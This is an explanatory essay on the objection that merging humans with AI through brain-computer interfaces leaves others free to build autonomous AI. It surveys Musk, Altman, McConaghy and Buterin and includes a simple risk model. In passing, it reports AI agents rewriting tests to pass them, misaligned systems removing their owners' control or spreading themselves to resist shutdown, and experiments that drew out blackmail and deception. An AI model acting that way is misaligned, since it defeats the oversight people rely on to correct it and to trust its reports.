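# The risk from autonomous AI systems that merging humans with AI would leave open

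## What merging with AI means

Merging with AI is the proposal that people couple themselves to AI systems so closely that person and machine think and act as one agent. Its best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. They present it as protection against falling behind AI or coming into conflict with it. One objection is that even if some people merge successfully, other people, companies or governments can still build AI systems with no human in them, and merged people would then face the same dangers from those systems.

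### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Most merging proposals rely on a brain-computer interface, or BCI, a device that records signals from the brain ("reading"), sends signals into it ("writing"), or both. Clinical definitions are a little narrower. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for doctors by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), uses one that requires a BCI to measure brain activity and convert it almost at once into something useful, and says it may also stimulate the brain. That definition would exclude a device that only writes, such as the cochlear implant, which *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* lists among the successes of neural stimulation. The difference hardly matters for merging, because signals would have to travel both ways.

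A good example of reading brain activity is a system used by a 45-year-old man with ALS, which had left him paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded activity every 80 milliseconds into probabilities for the sounds of English, and a language model works out the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaging 56 words a minute. He rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and he kept a full-time job.

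This device already contains AI, yet nobody would say the man has merged with AI. The software only transcribes his thoughts into text that he could once have spoken aloud.

Writing information into the brain is at a cruder stage than reading it out. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) worked with three paralysed men who had electrodes in the area of the brain that handles touch. Each man touched a picture on a tablet (a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key) and felt the stimulation as a touch moving across his other hand. He then adjusted four settings of the current until the sensation suited the object. The men described the sensations vividly, and one reported the silkiness and warmth of a cat. When the researchers later replayed the same signals without the pictures,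 two of the men picked the right object 36 and 37 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent, and the third did about as well as chance. In another test some weeks later, none of the three beat chance overall. The electrodes therefore conveyed a little information about texture and temperature, but far less than it would take to convey an idea.

### Enhancement, merge and alignment aid

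People who think BCIs could help with the dangers of AI have different uses in mind. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long sorted these uses into enhancement, merge and alignment aid, adapting a scheme from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

Enhancement means using a brain-computer interface (BCI) to make people smarter. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), a pseudonymous essay by niplav, suggests that an enhanced person might hold eleven items in mind at once instead of the usual seven or so, or pass a complicated mental model to a colleague without explaining it. *The Neglected Approaches Approach* describes how AE Studio set out in 2016 to invest the profits of a software business in BCIs, hoping to make people wise and capable enough to solve AI alignment. As AI progress sped up, the company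 decided to work on alignment directly.

Alignment aid leaves the person unchanged and uses their brain as a source of data. Developers train AI systems partly on human reactions, and a reaction typed on a keyboard carries little information. A person rating an AI's answers through a BCI might supply a much richer signal than a yes or a no. This would require only reading from the brain, and Long thinks existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough. Enhancement and merge also require writing to the brain, and probably breakthroughs in electrode materials and the surgery to implant them.

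In the remaining sense, merging means that the human and the AI become a single joint agent. The objection is about this kind of merging. It does not cover alignment aid, which is a way of improving the training of AI systems, whoever builds them, and is not meant to protect people by changing what they are. Enhancement is still relevant, because defenders of merging can fall back on the argument that much smarter people, however they became smarter, could perhaps deal with other people's AI. The broader term for this is augmentation, which means any technical increase in human mental ability, with or without AI. Merging is one kind of augmentation, and improving memory without AI would be another.

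It is harder to say what "one agent" means than advocates of merging tend to admit. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator does the arithmetic for its user without making the user any better at it. On the usual view, that makes it a tool, whereas an enhancement changes how the person functions. A merge would have to go further than enhancement. The most developed picture of one comes from Tim Urban's 2017 essay on Neuralink, which niplav quotes at length. In it, the merged person would experience the AI's solution to a problem as their own idea, and its disagreement with a plan would feel like being in two minds.

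niplav was not persuaded, and complained of finding no written explanation of how any of this would work. On niplav's reading most merging proposals come down to faster interaction between a person and a computer, and whatever a person could do through an implant they could probably do more slowly with a keyboard. Long, who is more hopeful about BCIs in general, also found it unclear what the proposals mean. This is a serious gap for anybody who wants to build such a thing. It does less damage to a discussion of the objection, which relies on one fairly modest feature of merging: the biological brain goes on doing some share of the thinking. That share is the human part of the merged system, and it could be large or very small.

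### Autonomous AI

An autonomous AI system pursues goals over many steps without a person deciding each step. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and tests, includes a scale that runs from AI as a tool, where a person controls the task and hands over the dull parts, to fully autonomous AI. Most systems called "agents" are less than fully autonomous.

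*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an AI system's autonomy can vary independently of its ability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. A developer can move a system between levels without changing the underlying model, by requiring a person's approval at more or fewer points. How much a human takes part is therefore largely the developer's choice.

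The paper illustrates all five levels with one request, in which a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The same request shows where merging would fit.

Someone using a chatbot asks for figures on a topic, reads the reply, distrusts one of the sources and asks again. The person decides every step, and the chatbot does nothing between questions. When a merged person started wondering about the topic, the figures would come to mind, along with a half-formed explanation and some doubts about it. They could not easily tell which of these thoughts came from their brain and which from the AI, but a human mind would be involved throughout.

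Suppose someone gives the request to an agent on Monday and does not look again until Friday. By then the agent has chosen its sources, written programs to analyse them, abandoned one line of inquiry and opened several more. A person set the goal, but no person took part in the thinking that produced the result. The agent is therefore an unmerged system, an autonomous AI with no human mind as a working part. "Unmerged" describes how the system works and leaves open who controls it, so an unmerged system can still have an owner, who may be careful and decent.

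The agent in this example extends abilities that AI systems already have. In 2025, leading systems became able to independently complete some software tasks that would take a human programmer several hours, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

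### The alignment problem and the coordination problem

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it directly. They train it by reinforcing behaviour that looks right to them, which can produce a system that does well in training but pursues something slightly different elsewhere. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Better knowledge of human wishes would not necessarily fix this, because an AI could understand what people want and still act on something else. In a reply to the forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav objected to the idea that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values, and said the difficulty lies in getting a system's thinking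 to aim at a chosen target at all. Misalignment also becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. If a capable system's goal differs from its owner's, the owner's ability to interrupt or correct it is an obstacle to that goal, so removing the owner's control becomes a useful step towards almost anything the system might be pursuing.

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. At a football match, a few people near the front stand up to see better. Those behind them then have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing, with sore legs and no better view than before. Anyone who sits down alone can't see the match. No one has to be malicious or stupid for this to happen, and a smarter crowd would not necessarily sit down, because standing is already the smart choice for each person. An agreement that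 people trust, or a steward who enforces one, might help. Companies and governments that develop AI can face a similar problem, because each has reason to build more capable and more autonomous systems before its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records that researchers at a workshop on brain technology considered slowing down AI so that brain technology could catch up. They thought this would be difficult, since it would require the whole community to cooperate against people's financial and personal incentives.

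### Granting that merging works

Much of the criticism of merging concerns what might happen to the person who merges. Implants carry risks of infection, bleeding and brain damage, and Erler and Müller add that a malicious outsider could hijack the device. niplav worries more that an AI able to write to the nervous system might take control of its host, because the brain has evolved to resist manipulation through speech much more than manipulation through its own neurons. If the AI part had goals of its own, it would have reason to get rid of a human who could overrule it, so merging seems to help only if the AI part is already aligned. People who suddenly became vastly more intelligent than their neighbours might also become "drunk with power".

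These are good reasons for caution, but the rest of the argument sets them aside. It assumes that merging works as hoped for those who undergo it: the interface is safe, merged people keep control of their AI part, and they mean well. This assumption is generous, perhaps wildly so, but it isolates the question of everyone else's AI. If merging failed for the people who underwent it, its effect on the outside world would be a secondary matter. If it succeeds and other AI systems are still dangerous, better implants and safer surgery will not by themselves remove that danger, and advocates of merging need some further answer.

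The assumption does not imply that everybody merges. That would be an odd thing to assume, since even Musk speaks of offering the technology to anyone who wants it. The assumption also leaves open how merged people would compare in ability with unmerged systems. niplav suspected that the human would become the bottleneck once AI passed human ability at most of what a task requires.

Participants in the 2023 workshop hoped that enhancing people with brain technology would keep humans ahead of AI and make them better at solving the alignment problem. The dispute about merging is similarly about whether merged people can stay ahead of unmerged AI systems and, if they cannot, whether they can make those systems safe or stop them.

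## The case that merged humans could keep pace

A drug or a gene edit would make people smarter by a fixed amount. That might put them ahead of AI for a while, but AI would keep improving. Merging seems to offer more, because a merged person could swap in a stronger AI part whenever one became available. Human ability would then rise along with AI, and no permanent gap would open.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy and Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, have each argued some version of the case that humans who merge with AI could keep pace with it. They differ, sometimes without saying so, about what would happen to the AI systems that nobody merges with.

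### Musk's fast link

Musk's version reached the public in 2017 through Tim Urban, who interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk divides the brain into two layers: the limbic system, which handles emotions and urges, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. He thinks most people have already added a digital "tertiary layer" of phones, laptops and applications, which makes them far more capable than their grandparents. He told Urban that one person with a laptop could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators.

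The weak point is the connection between the layers. People get information out of their heads by talking or typing, and Musk remarked that output had recently become slower as people switched from typing with ten fingers to two thumbs. Language also loses detail, because the speaker has to compress a thought into words and the listener has to guess at the original. Musk believed a direct link to the brain could improve on this by many orders of magnitude.

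Musk saw this as a matter of safety as well as convenience. With a slow link, he told Wait But Why, integration would be weak and the AI was "just going to go by itself". He thought a separate AI much more intelligent than people might have aims contrary to their interests, and that the more separate it was, the more likely it was to turn on them. With a fast enough link, the AI would relate to the cortex roughly as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex is the more intelligent of the two, but people don't see it as a rival to their appetites. Without such a link, Musk thought, even a good outcome would leave humans as something like house cats.

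Urban struggled to keep hold of the idea of being the AI rather than talking to it. He also asked whether an implant would be enough, since a computer would still think much faster than a brain. Musk conceded the difference and said that a faster link would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". His claim about the individual merged person is therefore fairly modest. Such a person would do better with the link than without it, but might still be slower than a machine on its own.

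Musk's plan would protect people mostly by spreading the power of AI among many of them. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI and that an AI would escape everyone's control. He and Altman founded OpenAI partly to prevent a monopoly. If one laboratory published its advances, thousands of other developers would be close behind whoever built a very powerful system first. Musk said it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. Neuralink was meant to extend the same approach to people's brains, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide about the future together. Urban took this to mean that no single person or machine could easily do harm on a mass scale, because so many others would have the power to check it.

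On this account, other people may well build unmerged AI, but merged people outnumber it. The account also depends on timing. Musk recognised this and did not want digital superintelligence to advance too far before an interface for merging existed. He had passed over genetic enhancement because people take twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could use a brain interface in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

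Neuralink's present work is medical. Musk founded the company in 2016 with eight scientists and engineers, and according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, it has begun human trials and raised $650 million in its Series C funding round. Its device is for people with paralysis, and the company hopes to restore vision and speech later. This fits the plan Musk described to Urban, in which people with strokes, paralysis or failing memories would come first. The medical focus is therefore poor evidence either that he has dropped the larger aim or that he still expects the implant to protect people from AI.

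### Altman's single team

In *The Merge*, a short essay from the same year, Altman based his case for merging on conflict more than speed. He assumed that people would build superhuman AI, since he believed that scientific advances happen eventually unless the laws of physics prevent them. He also argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that humans and AI should form one team whose members care about each other's well-being, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

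Altman's idea of a merge is much looser than Musk's. People might put electrodes in their brains or all become very close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had begun some years earlier, with phones, search engines and social media feeds. This breadth weakens the argument, because a person and a chatbot who become friends are still separate agents, and their friendship would prevent a conflict only if the chatbot already had friendly aims.

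The essay does not discuss AI systems that stay outside the merge, and Altman's reasoning works only if none of them matter. If humans merge with some AI systems while others remain separate, the world still has two contenders for dominance, one of which is now part human and part machine. There would be one team if countries agreed to build no powerful AI except the kind that people merge with. Altman may have had something like this in mind when he ended by calling for worldwide coordination, which he said was necessary and would be slow to arrive, but he did not say what countries should agree on. Such an agreement would also do more than merging itself to prevent a contest for dominance.

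Altman has remained interested in merging humans with AI. In a June 2025 blog post, covered by TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". On 15 January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-computer interface start-up, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a blog post whose writer regards his talk of human survival as a sales pitch. The company's name recalls the 2017 essay. The investment shows that Altman and OpenAI consider the technology worth funding, but protection from AI is only one of many reasons to want better brain interfaces.

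Altman's more recent public tone is harder to judge. In a critical article in July, The Nation (2026) claimed that "until very recently" he had been making it clear that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. The wording implies that he has since changed his message. But the magazine bases its account of his views on merging on the 2017 essay, so the article is weak evidence about whether he still offers merging as a defence.

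### McConaghy's race

McConaghy openly treats keeping pace with AI as a competition. In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he arrived at merging by ruling out the other responses to superintelligence. He calls his proposal bci/acc, for "brain-computer interface accelerationism", and considers it a branch of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology.

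McConaghy argues that slowing AI down would fail because there are "no actual brakes", since any country or company that carried on alone could dominate the rest. He thinks switching off a dangerous system would fail because a superintelligence would already have spread itself across many machines, as Bitcoin has. Better confinement would also fail, because people are gullible and someone would let the system out. He is more sympathetic to letting everybody build AI, so that many systems keep one another in check, but he objects that AI as a whole could still overtake humanity. His remaining option is to give humans a "competitive substrate", meaning physical equipment for thinking that can improve as quickly as the chips AI runs on.

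In a merged human, the brain's computing power would stay fixed while the silicon part's could grow. McConaghy puts one person's computing power at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, and he thinks a silicon co-processor could offer more than a hundred times the brain's computing power and storage. A slow link between the two would waste most of that. In a 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he described how the silicon part might grow as the link improved. It would start with perhaps a tenth of the brain's power, then match it, then become twice as powerful, then ten times, and eventually a thousand times.

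McConaghy also hopes that starting small will keep the silicon part aligned. He doubts that anyone could align a finished system a thousand times smarter than its makers, so he would begin with one no smarter than they are. The brain would correct it continually, much as developers train chatbots on human ratings, except that the ratings would come from one person in real time. By the time the silicon part was far more powerful, the brain would have been correcting it for years, and he hopes it would be the same person. Someone dying at ninety could then discard the biological brain, a step he compared to clipping a fingernail. No human part would remain, although he would insist that the person survives.

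McConaghy relies on consumer demand to make this happen fast enough. Neuralink must first engineer the implants, then win over regulators, and then persuade healthy people to have brain surgery. McConaghy would rather start with a product that doesn't require surgery, such as glasses that let people send messages silently by eye movement or brain signals. He thinks users would soon want more speed, especially once they saw what patients with implants could do. Western governments might then permit implants for healthy people because of the danger from AI. If they did not, he expects smaller, more ambitious countries to permit them first.

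On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy accepted that independent superintelligences would exist and might win. He estimated that they would arrive in three to ten years and thought brain interfaces were losing the race. The host, Jim Rutt, suggested that an AI working through a brain could fall so far behind the others that people who had tamed it would still have to deal with far more powerful systems. He compared the two to a skateboard and a Lamborghini. McConaghy agreed that this was the risk.

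McConaghy replied that humans already own the money, the factories and the computers, and a newly created AI would need time to acquire anything comparable. In chip design, where he used to work, a person still enters the password that releases $50 million to manufacture the chip. Merged people could use this head start to improve, particularly if a good share of humanity had merged. Rutt added that human-computer teams had beaten unaided chess programs for years, so merged people might have a similar period of advantage. McConaghy thought this gave them a realistic chance of keeping pace, but he didn't predict whether they would.

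The head start is real, but people have it without merging, including the people who build autonomous AI. A company that trains such a system can give it money and computers on its first day, so the system doesn't need to trick anyone into handing them over.

### Buterin's reason for going further

Buterin's case for merging humans with AI assumes that other people will build AI that isn't merged with humans. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he reasoned that only a world government able to find every small group with a few graphics processors could prevent someone from eventually creating a superintelligence, which might think a thousand times faster than people do. He thought no number of humans using their tools by hand could hold out against it, so he wanted people and computers to cooperate much more closely, starting with brain-computer interfaces.

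Speed matters to Buterin because it determines whether a person can still take part in decisions. FXStreet's *AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023) reported that a direct interface would shorten the exchange between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds and leave humans with "meaningful agency" over the world. If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than its user, then in the five seconds the user takes to read and click, it could do as much thinking as a person does in nearly an hour and a half. A designer in a hurry would be tempted to remove the user altogether. ForkLog reported that Buterin wanted a future in which people were more than household animals, so his standard was higher than the one Musk set with his comparison to cats.

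According to CryptoSlate, Buterin thought AI closely tied to human users carried less risk than AI operating independently, but he worried that merging would be irreversible and could give more power to people who already had plenty. He hoped that a security-minded open-source movement would lead the work, rather than closed companies and venture capital funds. Neuralink and Merge Labs do not fit that hope, since both are private companies with outside investors.

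In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said he was reluctant to rely on a pause because enforcing one would probably take something close to a global government, which people would then try to seize for their own purposes. He preferred to make humans stronger. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that limits on AI would require extraordinary surveillance and coercion, so humans will need to speed up their fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

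Buterin, McConaghy and Hyperdimensional recommend merging because they think it is too difficult or dangerous to stop everyone else from building powerful AI. They therefore can't easily answer the objection by saying that nobody will build unmerged AI.

### Matching AI and outnumbering it

Advocates often switch between two claims without distinguishing them. One is that a merged person will be as strong as any AI, and the other is that so many people will merge that unmerged AI will be marginal. Musk relies on the claim about numbers, Buterin is mostly concerned with strength, and McConaghy argues for both. Altman's 2017 argument needed neither, because he wrote as though nobody would be outside the merged group.

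The best reason to think merged humans could match unmerged AI systems is that both would use the same technology. When a company trains a better model, merged people could connect to it too, and they would then have everything the unmerged system had, plus a human brain. This would work only if the owners of the best models shared them promptly and the brain did not slow the combination down. Musk's answer to Urban suggests that he was unsure of the second condition.

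Even a small lag could become serious. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin pointed out that if all competitors grow exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same. If both double every year, a group with nine-tenths of the leader's ability will still have nine-tenths of it ten years later. But more capable AI may also improve itself faster, and then the leader pulls away. In a simple model of this, ability *x* grows at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so doubling a system's ability makes it grow four times as fast. If the leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.9, the follower is at about 4.7 when the leader reaches 10. A sudden breakthrough could be worse, because whoever found it might find all the other breakthroughs before anyone else caught up.

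Buterin was talking about rival AI projects in general, and he doubted that they would stay close to each other. His reasoning would favour merged people if they were ahead, but it would count against them if they started slightly behind, and upgrading their AI part later might not be enough to catch up.

Billions of merged people might be safe even if each was weaker than the best unmerged system, provided they acted together and no single system could do overwhelming damage before they responded. Merging would have to become as widespread as the mobile phone, a comparison Urban made, because a few thousand merged engineers would not be enough, however brilliant they were.

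Counting merged people can also be misleading, because each person has only one brain to connect, probably by surgery, while the owner of an autonomous AI can run as many copies as the available computers allow. A world with five billion merged people and a handful of AI companies might therefore contain more autonomous AIs than merged people. For unmerged AI to be marginal, merged people would have to control most of the computing power and keep control of it, even though others would have a strong incentive to use some of it for machines that work alone.

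## The objection that others can still build autonomous AI

Even if merged people controlled most of the world's computing power, somebody else would own the rest and could use it to build AI with no human in it. The objection to merging starts there. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Merging changes only the people who merge and the AI they merge with.
2. Nobody has to merge in order to build an autonomous AI.
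3. Some of those who can build one will have reason to do so.
4. One sufficiently capable misaligned system could harm everyone, including people who have merged.
5. Therefore merging leaves the alignment problem in place, and anyone who relies on merging for protection must also find a way to restrain the builders.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises alone, because merged people might be able to defeat a misaligned system, show its builders how to align it, or persuade them not to build it. The premises establish only that someone would have to do one of these things, since merging by itself does none of them. Most replies to the objection are claims that merged people would be good at one of them.

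### What supports the premises

Merging changes only those who merge. A vaccine can protect people who never took it, because vaccinated people pass on fewer infections, but an implant has no comparable effect on an AI system in somebody else's data centre. The forum post *Biological superintelligence* uses its title to mean any superhuman mind that works much as a human brain does, which could include a brain with implants. It claims that such minds would solve the alignment problem by avoiding it, provided they came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The enhanced mind itself might avoid the problem, but the post overlooks that somebody could still build AGI a few years later, and that system would need aligning.

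Merging may not work at all unless someone has already solved alignment. In a comment that a reader quoted under niplav's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that creating aligned AI through a brain interface basically requires an aligned AI to link with. If so, a world with successful merging would already have a solution that other developers could use. But that depends largely on how merged people keep control of their AI part. If the brain does it by constant correction, as McConaghy hopes, the method would not help with a system that has no brain in it. If the method works without a brain, other developers could adopt it, but they would still have to make the effort, and the safety would have come from alignment research rather than from merging.

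The second premise describes current practice, since developers build agents without merging with AI. The most interesting doubt about it comes from a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, which asked whether AI could reach AGI without people's tacit knowledge, the know-how they use constantly and cannot write down. Closer contact with brains might let AI systems draw on that knowledge. If the most capable AI needed a connection to a living brain, developers who left the human out would fall behind. But AI has become far more capable since the essay appeared, without any such connection. A developer who did need brain data could also record it from volunteers, train a system on it and then run the system alone.

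*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, gives economic and military reasons for building autonomous AI. Once a machine can do a job about as well as a person, it may cost less, work faster and for longer, and make fewer mistakes. A general system would be worth even more, because its owner would not have to redesign it for each new task. Armed forces also want to rely on fewer people. In 2000, the US Congress instructed the US armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

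The natural reply is that laws or treaties could change those incentives. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told Horgan that he did not see how any law could delay AI for very long on a planet where computers are everywhere. McConaghy agrees, although he wants to accelerate technology and Yudkowsky is frightened of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less fatalistic, noting that advanced research tends to need large investments, which governments might detect, and that many technologies have come under international regulation. Still, the premise requires only that some builders go ahead, so regulation would have to be very thorough to defeat it.

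The fourth premise is the most contested. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appears in an NPR report on people who want AI development to stop (Kaste, 2025). He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Such a system would not have to be vastly more intelligent than people, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, because it could have itself copied many times, and even one copy that thought twice as fast as any human would win at intellectual tasks with a time limit. Merged people would also be at risk, because they would need food and clean air like everybody else, as well as electricity and chips for the artificial half of their minds.

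There is some evidence that AI systems can behave badly in ways their makers did not intend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that research designed to elicit misaligned behaviour has turned up blackmail, deception and cheating. It adds that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, though this is a personal judgement. Such experiments can show that bad behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur unprovoked, or to whether a system could cause a catastrophe while capable people were trying to stop it. Musk disputes the premise that one could when he argues that one Superman is no great threat on a planet full of them, as does anyone who claims that merged people could keep pace with AI.

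The premise is too narrow in one respect, because it mentions only misaligned systems. An AI aligned with a murderous owner would also be dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped anyone's control. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse, and police later found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The good intentions of people who had merged with AI would not protect anyone from a group like that if it had a capable AI of its own.

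### Holdouts and competition

Some critics of merging worry about AI built by people who do not merge. Others think competition will reward whoever leaves the human out.

Even if merging were safe, cheap and a great advantage, some people would refuse it on religious or medical grounds, and some governments would forbid it. Hyperdimensional, which favours merging, hoped people would be able to opt out but doubted that markets alone would allow it, since those who merged would probably outcompete those who did not, "perhaps comically so". It therefore called for governments to protect people who declined. But those people could have an autonomous AI compete on their behalf, and they would have a stronger reason to do so than merged people, who would think faster.

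Even if every company and army tried merging its staff with AI, some might find that the human part slowed them down or cost them money, and remove it. Sotala and Yampolskiy described how this had already happened with simpler software. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. The US military was seeking to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. Some missile-defence systems already left their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the same wherever stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters, because anyone whose rivals hand control to machines may have little choice but to follow.

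A trader merged with an AI would be faster than one using a keyboard, but a trading program would be faster still because it would not have to wait for a human brain. niplav suggested that a very capable AI might also use concepts so strange that it would have to translate them before its human part could follow. If the human part helped more than it hindered, merged systems would not be at a disadvantage, but people who refused to merge could still build autonomous AI.

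Competition could also push merged people to delegate more of their own thinking to AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over more and more of their skills to external modules that are not conscious. Some modules might change their users' values and still give them enough of an advantage to outcompete people who refused. If merged people keep control of their AI part, as assumed, the AI could not overrule them, but they could still choose to delegate. A company with a merged workforce could end up with unmerged systems without dismissing anybody, by reducing each person's share of the thinking a little every year.

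The two worries also imply different numbers of dangerous systems. Only a few holdouts might have serious computing power, and a watchful merged majority could perhaps contain them. Competition, however, would keep producing unmerged systems, some of them built by merged people.

### How the objection developed

The worry about competition is the older of the two. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected early versions of it in a section called "Enhance human capabilities", which covers proposals to let people compete with AGI on equal terms. They agreed that if people could improve as much as AI did, gains in AI capability would in principle not be a problem.

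Several writers have doubted that merging with computers would let people keep up with AI. In 1992 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the human mind evolved for a very different environment from a digital one, and that people could stay competitive only by turning into something very unlike a human. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who supports connecting brains to computers, conceded in 2001 that it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. In 2005 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that there was no point in merging, because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant.

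Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed that the speed of the biological part would limit anyone whose brain was still partly biological. They preferred mind uploading, running a copy of a particular human mind as software, but thought AGI would probably outperform uploads in every field eventually too. Even so, they listed merging with machines among the most promising medium-term proposals. Uploads that were temporarily ahead might help control unsafe systems until somebody built safe ones. Their survey therefore contains both the objection and a moderate reply to it, that merging could give people more time to build safe AI.

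Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the worry about holdouts elsewhere in the survey, where they wrote that regulating AGI would take global cooperation, since "the non-cooperation of even a single nation might lead to catastrophe". They did not apply the point to merging, but it carries over, because a country that builds AGI is equally dangerous whether everyone else is merging or regulating.

niplav seems to have reached the objection independently in 2021. A reader then pointed out the relevant passages from the 2015 survey in the comments, and niplav admitted to having done little research beforehand. The essay states the competitive worry plainly: merged systems might lose out to AI-only systems with no human part. It also adds a piece of arithmetic. If an interface makes people twice as fast at supervising AI, a doubling in the AI's speed or intelligence cancels the gain, and nothing stops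 the AI from doubling again.

niplav also expected brain interfaces to help the people who make AI more capable as much as the people who try to make it safe. Unless the devices made their users wiser as well as cleverer, their widespread use might do no good on balance. This bears on the assumption that merged people mean well. Many AI researchers today mean well and are extremely intelligent, and on niplav's view some of them are nevertheless building something they would reject on reflection.

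*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, puts the objection most bluntly. He predicted that humans combined with AI would soon do worse than AI alone, as happened in chess, and that combining them would stop helping before anyone could merge. He thought some rich eccentrics might merge anyway and end up slightly less far behind the machines than everyone else. If he is right about the timing, the objection hardly matters, because merging would come too late to be much use.

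Nielsen raised a different objection, that plans to "uplift" people with brain interfaces or genetic engineering misunderstood the danger. He thought the danger comes from greater intellectual ability giving access to catastrophic technology, whether that ability is in humans or machines. Cleverer people would probably find the dangerous technologies sooner. The objection is somewhat weaker if merged people mean well, though their discoveries could still leak.

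Nielsen thinks an unrestricted AI system is inherently easier to build than an aligned one, because understanding the world is a clear goal, while people have to agree on what an AI should refuse to do and keep revising it. National militaries and many open-source groups would set different limits from a company selling a chatbot. Making one system safe, whether by aligning it or by including a human in it, therefore does little to make the next builder's system safe.

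### Twenty developers

Merging could reduce the risk even if only some developers did it. If 20 developers of advanced AI each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a year without one would be 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, which leaves a yearly risk of about 33 percent. If 15 of them merged with their AI and became perfectly safe, the yearly risk would fall to about 10 percent, all of it from the other five.

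That is a large improvement, but the risk accumulates. For *n* unmerged developers over *t* years it is 1 − 0.98^(*n*×*t*).

| Developers who merge | Developers still unmerged | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33% | 98% |
| 15 | 5 | 10% | 64% |
| 19 | 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even with three-quarters of the developers perfectly safe, a catastrophe within ten years is still more likely than not. If no one else merges, the remaining five would each have to reduce their yearly chance of causing one from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent to bring the ten-year risk below 10 percent. That reduction would have to come from alignment research or regulation.

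The 2 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The example also assumes that the developers fail independently, which is doubtful. They use similar training methods and may share the same mistakes. In the extreme case, because of one shared hidden flaw, either all of them or none of them would fail in a given year, and 20 developers would be no more dangerous than one. The yearly risk would then stay at 2 percent until the last developer merged, so merging only some of them would not reduce it.

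The number of unmerged developers might also rise above five. If leaving the human out were profitable, newcomers would enter, and with ten unmerged developers the yearly risk would be back up to 18 percent. However, the calculation assumes that merged developers do nothing to reduce the risk from the others. If they prevented half of the catastrophes that the other five would have caused, the ten-year risk would drop from 64 percent to about 40 percent. A defender of merging should therefore concentrate on what merged people could do about everyone else.

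### Who the other builders are

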